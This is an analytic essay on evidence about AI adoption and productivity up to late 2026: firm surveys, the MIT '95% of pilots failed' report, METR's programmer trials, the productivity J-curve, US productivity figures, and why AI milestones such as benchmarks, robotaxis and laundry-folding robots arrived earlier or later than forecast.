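Other sources give much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a corporate card provider. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

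| Who is counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| All US firms with employees, November 2026 | 25% |
| US firms, weighted by number of employees, around January 2026 | 32% |
| US firms with at least 250 employees, October 2026 | 41% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% |
| Businesses in Ramp's records, September 2026 | More than 50% |
| Firms in the four-country executive survey, early 2026 | 69% |

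These figures are compatible, because most firms are very small. If nine firms with five employees each do not use AI and one with 500 employees does, only 10% of firms use AI, but 92% of employees work for one that does. Some employees also use chatbots at work without the survey respondent's knowledge. Ramp's records include only companies that pay for AI, so they miss free tools, and Ramp's customers may not be typical businesses.

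Whether Gartner's forecast that 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI by 2026 came true depends on which companies count as enterprises. Gartner generally means large organisations, and it counted any that had used a generative AI model. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey, 79% of organisations regularly used generative AI in at least one part of the business. The forecast has probably come true for large companies, but it would be far too high for all the firms in the Census Bureau's survey.

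### What executives report

AI has not yet made much difference to most companies' results. In the same McKinsey survey, only 39% of respondents said AI had affected their organisation's operating profit, and most of those put the effect at less than 5%. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years.

Those executives did expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly 0.5 points a year, about a third of Goldman's forecast and several times Acemoglu's. They expected output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%, so about half of the gain would come from producing more.

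Low use is one reason for the small effects so far. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled their speed during that time, it would save them 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

*AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, also describes adoption among American firms as widespread but shallow. The executives it surveyed believed AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains. Those gains came mainly from new products and extra demand, and less from cutting costs. Acemoglu's calculation counts only cost savings, so it leaves out gains from new products and extra demand.

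### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

In July 2025, Project NANDA, a group at MIT that works on networks of AI agents, published *The GenAI Divide*, a report claiming that 95% of organisations were getting no return from their spending on generative AI. News reports often turned this into a claim that 95% of company pilots had failed.

The group interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. It estimated that 60% of organisations had investigated AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

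The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. If 20% reached a pilot and 5% succeeded, the failure rate among organisations that ran a pilot was 75%. The report's figures for general chatbots such as ChatGPT were much better. About 50% of organisations had piloted one and 40% had put one into use, but these figures do not measure profit.

The sample is also very small for such a precise claim. If the 5% came from the 52 interviews, it represents about three organisations. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 16%, and people who agree to interviews or attend AI conferences are not a random sample.

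Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute, a training company, was among the critics who objected to the method and the narrow definition of success. The researchers looked for a return about six months after the pilot, which is early for a project that requires new ways of working. They relied on what people told them about profits, and many companies had not measured the effect. A tool that saves every employee an hour a week could count as a failure if the company had not calculated what that time was worth. The researchers' group also had an interest in the result, because it promotes agents that remember and adapt, which the report recommends as the solution.

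The report is still useful evidence that many pilots stall. A 2025 survey by S&P Global found that the average company had dropped 46% of its AI proofs of concept before putting them into use. That figure covers all kinds of AI, but it suggests Gartner's forecast of at least 30% was right. Dropping a proof of concept isn't necessarily a failure, since companies run cheap trials to find out which ideas are worth pursuing.

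### METR's trial with programmers

Executives and employees may misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR tested this with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

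Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Economists and machine-learning researchers had forecast time savings of nearly 40%.

The true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The setting was difficult for AI because the programmers already knew their code very well, so they needed less help than a newcomer would, and the projects had high standards that nobody had fully written down. The programmers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting the rest. The result shows that even skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, but it does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general.

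METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, while newly recruited ones took 4% less. Neither result clearly ruled out a slowdown. These two figures are the ends of the range that Lifland and colleagues cited in August.

METR itself considered the new results unreliable, partly because some of AI's keenest users had not taken part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. For example, if AI saved 40% of the time on half of all tasks and nothing on the rest, the average saving would be 20%. If programmers held back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial would measure a saving of only about 13%. Agents had also made time harder to record, because a programmer could start one on a task and do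 something else while it ran.

AI had probably begun to speed up these programmers by early 2026, but the trial can't show by how much. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the first trial's result is not a reliable estimate of AI's effect on programmers in December 2026.

### From access to measured output

Suppose an insurance company wants to use AI to settle claims. Buying access takes a few days. In the pilot, a small team tests the system on old claims that someone has selected and tidied up, and the results look good.

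To handle real insurance claims, an AI system needs policy records, medical reports and a connection to the payment system. The company has to decide what the AI may read, what it may change, how much it may pay out and who is responsible for mistakes. The records may be spread across several old databases with conflicting information. The company can run a pilot without solving these problems, which is one reason a successful pilot may not lead to deployment.

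After a company gets an AI system running, it still has to redesign the work around it. An insurance claim might take 20 days to settle, though an assessor works on it for only four hours. If AI halves those four hours, the customer gets the money two hours sooner. Most of the 20 days is spent waiting for documents and approvals, so the company must also change who approves what and in which order. Meta's retreat from its plan to hand over much of its teams' work to agents suggests that redesigning work is difficult even for a company that builds AI.

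The assessors then need to learn which of the AI's answers to trust. If they trust too few, they will redo its work, and if they trust too many, the company will pay false claims. METR's first trial suggests that they may be slow to notice which mistake they are making.

Finally, the time saved has to produce something statisticians can count. A claims assessor who saves an hour a day may spend it writing kinder letters, which customers appreciate but which do not count as extra output. The company's measured productivity rises only if it handles more claims with the same staff, handles the same number with fewer people, or charges more for a better service.

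Even when AI works well, its effect on national output can be small, as a rough calculation shows. According to Todd, AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. In a study of customer service agents at one company, AI raised the number of problems each agent resolved per hour by about 15%. The same gain across 5.7% of all work would raise total output by about 0.9%, or by about 0.4% if only half of the gain became measurable output.

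### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can even fall while companies are preparing to use a new technology, before rising later. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a research organisation in Washington, Syverson explains that companies must invest in training, new procedures and reorganisation. Accountants record the cost but rarely count the result as output.

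A hypothetical firm has 100 employees and $10 million in annual sales. It moves five people from their usual jobs to redesign its work around AI, and sales fall to $9.5 million. Measured productivity falls by 5%. But if the new procedures are worth $0.5 million, the firm has produced as much as before. The next year the five return to their usual jobs, and the new procedures raise everyone's output by 4%, so sales reach $10.4 million. Measured productivity has risen by 9.5% in a year, although the true improvement is 4%.

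For a whole economy, measured TFP growth falls short of true growth by approximately

s₁g₁ − s₂g₂

where s₁ is the unmeasured investment as a share of output and g₁ is its growth rate, while s₂ is the share of income earned by the unmeasured assets that companies have already built up and g₂ is the growth rate of those assets. Early on, the first term is larger. If unmeasured investment is 2% of output and grows by 30% a year, it hides 0.6 points of growth. Later the investment levels off and the second term takes over. If the accumulated assets earn 3% of income and grow by 10% a year, measured growth is 0.3 points too high.

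With earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade. Companies' experiences with AI are consistent with the theory. In Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, divides companies into three groups. Some have become less productive because they employ many people to work out how to use AI, most barely use it, and perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and become much more productive.

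The J-curve can be used to excuse almost any disappointing result. If productivity is weak, AI may be in the early part of the curve, or it may not be very useful. According to Fortune (2026), Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation figures in February 2026 and left both possibilities open. A fair test would follow individual companies to see whether those that spent most on reorganising and training later gained most.

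### The national figures

American output per hour has not dipped. It grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and by about 2.2% a year from mid-2022, according to Syverson. It grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The figure in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is higher because it is the growth in that quarter alone, expressed as an annual rate. Productivity grew by about 0.9% in that quarter, so it must have grown at an annual rate of only about 1.6% over the previous three quarters.

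The acceleration began a few months before ChatGPT came out, so AI cannot have started it. Syverson points out that Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at an unusual rate as the pandemic eased. Federal Reserve staff reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), describing AI's effect on productivity so far as small. Even if AI had caused the whole increase of 0.7 points a year, that would be less than half of what Goldman forecast for the period after widespread adoption.

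AI may have contributed since then. If so, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson finds such a pattern, but it is too weak to rule out chance, mainly because retail became much more productive while using little AI. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, also find faster growth in industries that use more AI, but conclude that this explains little of the national change.

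Economists disagree about whether the acceleration is real. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that it disappears after adjusting for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment. But in February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the take-off was finally visible, because official revisions had cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, and fewer workers had evidently produced the same output. In March Alex Imas also changed his mind, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, after an upward revision to productivity. Such revisions can show that productivity rose, but not that AI caused the increase.

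Furman's estimate is a reasonable middle position. In July he thought AI had added perhaps 0.5 points in total to productivity since 2019, which is close to the rough calculation above. In November he called the signs of AI's effect "debatable and not large".

AI has had a clearer effect on spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Roughly three-quarters of the spending went on imports, which are subtracted when GDP is calculated. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, so GDP does not change. The rise in share prices also encourages people to spend more, and including it brings the total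 effect on GDP to about 0.6%.

None of that 0.6% is a productivity gain from using AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it.

### Why AI companies' revenue beat the forecasts

AI companies grew much faster than expected, while their customers reported small gains. The AI Digest's readers forecast that by the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue (the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year). The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

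Epoch AI found that the survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling from the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

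OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue is strong evidence that many customers find AI useful, because they keep paying and buying more. Productivity gains could still be small, mainly because the American economy is so large. The two companies' combined revenue of $100 billion in July is about 0.3% of the roughly $34 trillion annual GDP implied by Furman's figures, and some of that revenue comes from other countries. For AI to have raised American output by 1%, customers would have needed to produce more than $3 of extra output for every dollar they paid the two companies.

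National accounts also treat most business purchases of AI as a cost of production. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and does no more work than before, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises, but the law firm's falls by the same amount. The spending adds to GDP only when the buyer produces more or is a consumer, a government or a foreign company.

The spending is also uneven. In May 2026, about 40% of American firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI, compared with 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). AI companies can earn a great deal of revenue from a few thousand software companies that run agents all day, even if little changes in shops, hospitals or building firms.

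Some customers are also paying for AI before they benefit from it. The insurer in the earlier example would pay for its system throughout the pilot and reorganisation, perhaps for years before its output rose. Revenue growth shows that companies expect AI to be worth the money, but it doesn't show how many of them will be right.

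## What separates the late milestones from the early ones

AI companies' revenue depends on adoption, which is usually slow, yet it beat the forecasts. Folding laundry only requires a good enough robot, and it is nearly five years late. There are six main explanations for why some milestones come late and others early. A milestone should come sooner if:

- a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded
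- one success in many attempts is enough
- training data are cheap
- the task needs no physical action
- it concerns what AI can do, not how widely people use it
- the forecaster had nothing to gain from an early date.

Each explanation fits several cases and fails on others.

### Automatic checking

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt, and a computer can grade millions of attempts cheaply. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He lists five conditions that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the quality of the solution, and the check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them. A mathematics problem with a known answer meets the first four,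 while a market analysis meets almost none.

The best evidence for this explanation is an experiment in which the same agents did both kinds of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

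The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults along the way, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

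The engineering and the research were both digital, and the agents had the same resources for both, so neither a lack of data nor a need for physical action can explain the difference. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. But the experiment covered only two papers, the graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and the best models are now stronger than either model tested.

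Developers can also create checks where none exist. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how feasible it would be to train AI on job tasks through reinforcement learning. It counts even subjective tasks as feasible if developers can break them into criteria that a program can check. Progress that is slow today for lack of a check may therefore speed up.

SWE-bench Verified is the main counterexample to this explanation, because a computer marks it and scores still fell below the forecast for 2025. Bad tests may be part of the reason. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject a correct solution. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed, though Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10% still contain errors. Epoch AI doubts that these errors held scores down to 80.9%,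 because the models it ran had together solved 87% of the problems.

The forecast was probably too high. The AI Digest's readers predicted 88%, which meant they expected one system to do better than all of those models combined. Some had argued that the problems especially suited models trained to reason, so they had already accounted for the advantage of automatic checking but overestimated it.

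A property that speeds up progress makes a milestone arrive earlier than forecast only if the forecaster underestimates its effect. All five benchmarks in that survey are scored automatically, yet the results fell on both sides of the forecasts. Scores on OSWorld and on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, were well above the forecasts. Scores on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, matched the forecasts almost exactly, and the score on SWE-bench Verified was below its forecast.

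### One success or many

A famous problem needs only one correct proof, so a system that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts can still solve it, but a phone-banking system with that success rate would be useless. If the attempts are independent, 1,000 of them give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 make success almost certain. The group of OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 working at once, though they shared ideas, so their attempts were not independent.

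This explanation depends on the previous one, because something has to find the one good attempt among thousands of bad ones. Lean can do that for a proof, but there is no equivalent for business plans.

Milestones that require an AI system to succeed every time should take longer to reach, and the evidence on reliability supports this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy improved much more than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service and hardly at all on a broader set of assistant tasks. The study also explains why coding assistants spread despite their mistakes. A programmer reviews the code before it takes effect, so the assistant can be useful without being dependable, whereas no one reviews the refunds that an agent issues by itself.

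Some early milestones, however, required more than one success. FrontierMath and OSWorld scores are averages over many tasks, and both beat at least some of the forecasts. Repeated attempts help most with discoveries and records, but too few of the forecasts were about these for repeated attempts to explain the general pattern.

### Data and physical action

Training data are easy to get when people have already produced them for other reasons, as with text and code, or when a computer can generate practice examples. Neither is true for household robots. Radiology is a less obvious example of the same problem. Hospitals hold huge numbers of scans, but experts have to label them.

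Angry Birds is an exception, because the milestone was late even though a program can practise the game without limit and gets a score after every shot. The delay may have been due to a lack of effort from well-funded labs, which is not among the six explanations.

Physical action slows progress because each attempt takes real time, causes wear and may be dangerous. Wei thinks AI has advanced faster in the digital world than in the physical one because attempts can be repeated faster there. But robots reached the milestone for running 5 km about two years early.

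Humanoid robots have kept improving. On 22 August 2026 one ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that the robot record was 8.86 seconds by 25 August. Operators had to guide the robots throughout the first robot half-marathon in 2025, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), but the winner a year later steered itself.

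Running has the other advantages, including easy practice and automatic scoring, and a robot needs only one good run to set a record. Reading scans, staffing call centres and doing office work need no robot, yet all three are behind at least some forecasts. Physical action probably matters mainly because it tends to make data expensive to collect and results slow to check, and robots can advance quickly where it does neither.

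### Capability and adoption

Adoption adds delays that have little to do with how good AI is. Customers have to hear about a product, pay for it, get permission to use it and change how they work. An adoption milestone also cannot arrive before the capability it relies on, so a forecaster who considers only the capability will predict a date that is too early. Driverless taxis at scale and the replacement of call-centre staff both fit this explanation.

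Adoption forecasts have mostly been late when they required AI to replace people or change the output of a whole organisation. Growth in AI revenue did not require companies to reorganise, and it can happen quickly if a small group of customers, such as software companies, uses AI heavily. Gartner's forecast that more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI by 2026 did not require reorganisation either, and it probably came true because any use counted.

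Forecasts of society's response to AI can also be too high or too low. In the survey whose respondents underestimated AI revenue by almost half, the median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual figure was about 0.6%.

The distinction between capability and adoption cannot explain laundry folding or Angry Birds either. Both milestones concern capability, and neither needs a single customer.

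### The forecaster's stake

A company leader who needs investors, staff and publicity has reason to forecast an early date. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Andrej Karpathy believes the need to raise money has pushed AI leaders into unrealistic promises. Elon Musk's forecasts for robotaxis and humanoid robots fit that explanation well.

Todd found that what company leaders said would happen within six months took between six and 18 months, a slip ratio of between 1 and 3. This suggests the bias is not large everywhere, because if it were, he should have found the leaders far too optimistic.

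Some longer forecasts fall inside this range. In software work at the leading AI companies, Sam Altman's January 2025 forecast about agents that year took at most about 1.4 times as long to come true as he allowed. Dario Amodei's forecast about code took 2.3 to 3.2 times as long at Anthropic. Tesla's Optimus, promised in April 2022 for production in 2023, took about 2.6 times as long. But Musk's 2019 promise of more than a million robotaxis by 2020 is still unmet after more than four times as long as he allowed.

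Todd's upper limit also needs caution, because he looked back over only 18 months. A six-month promise that took three years could not have come true in that period. His rule describes kept promises well, mostly those about software, but it is less useful for promises not yet kept.

People with little to gain have also made predictions that were too early, including the AI researchers who expected robots to fold laundry by 2022. Other forecasts were accurate despite the forecaster's commercial interest, such as Waymo's 2025 statement that it would open in five more American cities by the end of 2026, a target it beat. A company announcing its own plans for the next year has better information than an outsider and would be embarrassed to miss them.

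### Thirteen milestones compared

In the table, "yes" means a milestone has the property that should make it come sooner. The result compares the milestone with the forecast named, not with every forecast of that milestone.

| Milestone and forecast | Automatic check | One success enough | Cheap data | No physical action | Capability only | No stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Prize-type problem (researchers, about 2054) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early |
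| FrontierMath: 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early |
| OSWorld: 60% by end of 2025 (AI Digest) | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early |
| Robot beats best 5 km runners (researchers, 2028) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Early |
| AI revenue: $16 billion by end of 2025 (AI Digest) | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Early |
| Five more cities by end of 2026 (Waymo) | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Early |
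| SWE-bench Verified: 88% by end of 2025 (AI Digest) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Late |
| Angry Birds (researchers, 2019) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Late |
| AI writes 90% of code, judged at Anthropic (Amodei, September 2025) | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Late |
| Laundry folding (researchers, 2022) | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Late |
| AI reads scans better than radiologists (Hinton, 2021) | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Late |
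| Agents change office work outside software (Altman, 2025) | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Late |
| More than a million robotaxis (Musk, 2020) | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Late |

Several entries are matters of judgement. Hinton, for example, had no radiology product to sell, but he had spent his career on deep learning. For AI revenue, the first four columns describe the products customers were buying, many of which were for writing code.

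Automatic checking separates the two groups fairly well. Four of the six early milestones can be checked fully automatically, compared with two of the seven late ones. But a split at least this strong in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in five, even if the 13 milestones were a random sample, which they are not.

All six milestones with a full automatic check also concern capability and were forecast by people without a stake, so the table cannot show which of these three properties mattered. Isolating the effect of one property would require pairs of milestones that differ only in that property. Such pairs are rare because six yes-or-no properties can combine in 64 ways.

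Three pairs of milestones do differ only in whether they require physical action. The running race and the Millennium problem were both early, while Musk's robotaxis and Altman's office agents were both late. In the third pair, Waymo's new cities did better than Altman's agents. These comparisons suggest that physical action doesn't in itself make milestones late, though three pairs prove little.

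The six properties cannot be the whole explanation, because some milestones have identical entries but different results. FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and Angry Birds have the same entries, but FrontierMath came early and the other two came late. Waymo's new cities and Musk's million robotaxis also match in every column, but the forecasts differed, since Waymo promised five cities and Musk's company promised a million cars.

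### Slow progress or an early forecast

A milestone can be late because progress was slow or because the forecast was unreasonable. Comparing several forecasts of the same capability helps distinguish the two. Progress was probably slow if even cautious people with no stake in the capability expected it sooner, but the forecast was probably unreasonable if only the people selling it did.

Laundry folding is late because progress was slow, since hundreds of researchers who weren't selling robots expected it within a few years. Driverless taxis were late mostly because the companies' forecasts were too optimistic. Ford and Lyft expected them to be in wide use by 2021, while Rodney Brooks predicted in 2018 that they would reach ten major cities no earlier than 2025. Waymo reached ten in 2026, about five years after the companies' dates and consistent with Brooks's prediction.

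Whether driverless trucking arrived late depends on the forecast. Aurora carried its first freight with nobody in the cab about 16 months after its own target. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected machines to match truck drivers by 2027, so Aurora was ahead of their forecast, although driving between depots on one highway is only part of a trucker's job.

Agents are a more extreme example, late against Altman's forecast for office work but early against most forecasts of what they could do in software. In spring 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave even odds that an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median dates of 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. In April, the best model could already complete tasks of about three hours at that success rate. If that length doubles every 3.6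 months, as METR estimates for tasks that models complete 50% of the time, it would pass eight hours in about five months, years before the experts' date.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported that researchers in 2023 gave at least even odds that AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch by itself by 2028. The best agents can probably do that already. Whether AI agents are late or early therefore depends on the task and the forecaster.

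### The case for slow diffusion

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually. They separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Something different limits how fast each stage can move, so rapid progress in methods does not guarantee rapid adoption. They expect transformative economic effects to take decades.

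Companies may have to redesign their work around AI before they get most of its benefit, as factory owners did with electric motors. Manufacturers began selling electric motors in the 1880s, but factories did not use them widely until the 1920s, according to Understanding AI. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one central shaft. With electricity, each machine could have its own motor, but owners gained most of the benefit only after they had redesigned the building and the work inside it.

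Counting users can make adoption look faster than it is. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, but it is still a small share of all work.

The main objection is that AI needs far less new equipment than electricity did. A company can give a thousand employees a chatbot in an afternoon, and AI revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that buying AI is only the start of adoption, and most firms' lack of productivity gains supports them. Programming, where agents have improved most, is a harder problem for their view because it has changed in about two years, not decades. But programmers had unusual advantages, including automatic tests and a habit of reviewing each other's code, so other professions may not change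 as quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of AI as normal technology is about what happens after a capability exists, so a new model's performance is not evidence for or against it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that readers who came round to the theory out of disappointment with GPT-5 may have misunderstood it. The theory's focus makes it compatible with almost everything in the mathematics record, but also hard to test quickly.

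Their more recent work does make claims about capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is the shadow-research experiment, which Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on. The experiment shows a gap in mid-2026, but a single round of tests cannot show that the gap is growing. The sixfold rise on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, suggests that AI is also improving quickly at some tasks without automatic checks.

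In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) says the theory holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. This is a big concession, since his opponents expect AI to do that. But he also predicts that no achievement in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, a bolder claim because it covers self-improving AI too.

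He expects AI to do every task that people can specify precisely. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him as saying that people will keep the work between those tasks, including deciding what to do next. His distinctive prediction is therefore that highly capable AI could exist for years while most people still have jobs, though very different ones.

### The case that delays will shrink

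The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects AI to take over AI research and then remove many of the remaining obstacles. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. None of the other positions implies a date this early. If they are right, the milestones that are late because AI is not good enough, such as reliable office agents, could all arrive within months of one another.

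One forecasting group estimated in several ways when AI would be able to replace a leading company's human researchers. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave the second half of 2027. The group's full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate of the current speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. These results are not independent, because the same METR estimate was the biggest influence on the group's forecasts.

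The group's dates have also moved a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, an AI worth more to a company than all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months to April. By August, his median had moved to November 2027. It is sensible to update a forecast on new evidence, but a date that has moved two years earlier in eight months could move again.

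A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a milestone is ten years away and research accounts for a fraction s of the wait. If AI makes research k times as fast and changes nothing else, the wait becomes

10 × (1 − s + s/k) years.

If a milestone is ten years away and research accounts for 90% of that time, making research five times as fast shortens the wait to 2.8 years. If research accounts for only 20%, the same speedup shortens the wait to 8.4 years, and even infinitely fast research would save only two years.

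Office agents are probably closer to the first case, because they mostly lack ability. AI that reads scans on its own is closer to the second. The Swedish mammography trial had to follow women for two years after screening, and faster AI research cannot shorten that period. Robotaxis also need hundreds of millions of miles on real roads before anyone can confirm how often they kill people.

The AI Futures Project could reply that AI able to do all white-collar work would also speed up much of the rest, since it could run trials, write applications to regulators and reorganise companies. But patients, regulators and customers would still have to agree, and they may want more time because the technology is changing fast.

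Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether developers can build human-level AI away from ordinary use. If they can, slow adoption will not hold back AI's abilities, and the AI Futures Project's schedule is plausible. If AI has to learn its remaining skills by doing real jobs, slow adoption will also slow the research. The agents' failure at open-ended research is modest evidence that AI needs this experience, while the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic is evidence that it does not.

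### The case for slow deployment

Brooks thinks people go wrong by assuming that research, hype, large-scale deployment and change across the economy all move at the same speed. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction, but Brooks is more doubtful about the technology itself. He predicts that the hands of robots in real use will remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036, and that the success of driverless taxis will depend on how often people have to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory does not depend on either prediction, and fully automated research in 2027 would cast serious doubt on the first.

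His example of fast deployment is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years. He calls that growth rate, about 38% a year, very high for any complex technology to sustain. AI revenue has grown much faster, but software is easy to copy, so Waymo is the better comparison. Its fleet roughly doubled in the ten months to June 2026.

If Waymo's fleet of 3,800 cars grew 38% a year, it would reach a million in about 2043. If it kept doubling every ten months, it would reach a million in early 2033. The later date deserves more weight than the recent growth suggests, because a small fleet is easier to double than a large one and Waymo's cars are now off the freeways with no date for their return. Either way, the million robotaxis that Musk promised for 2020 would come more than a decade late.
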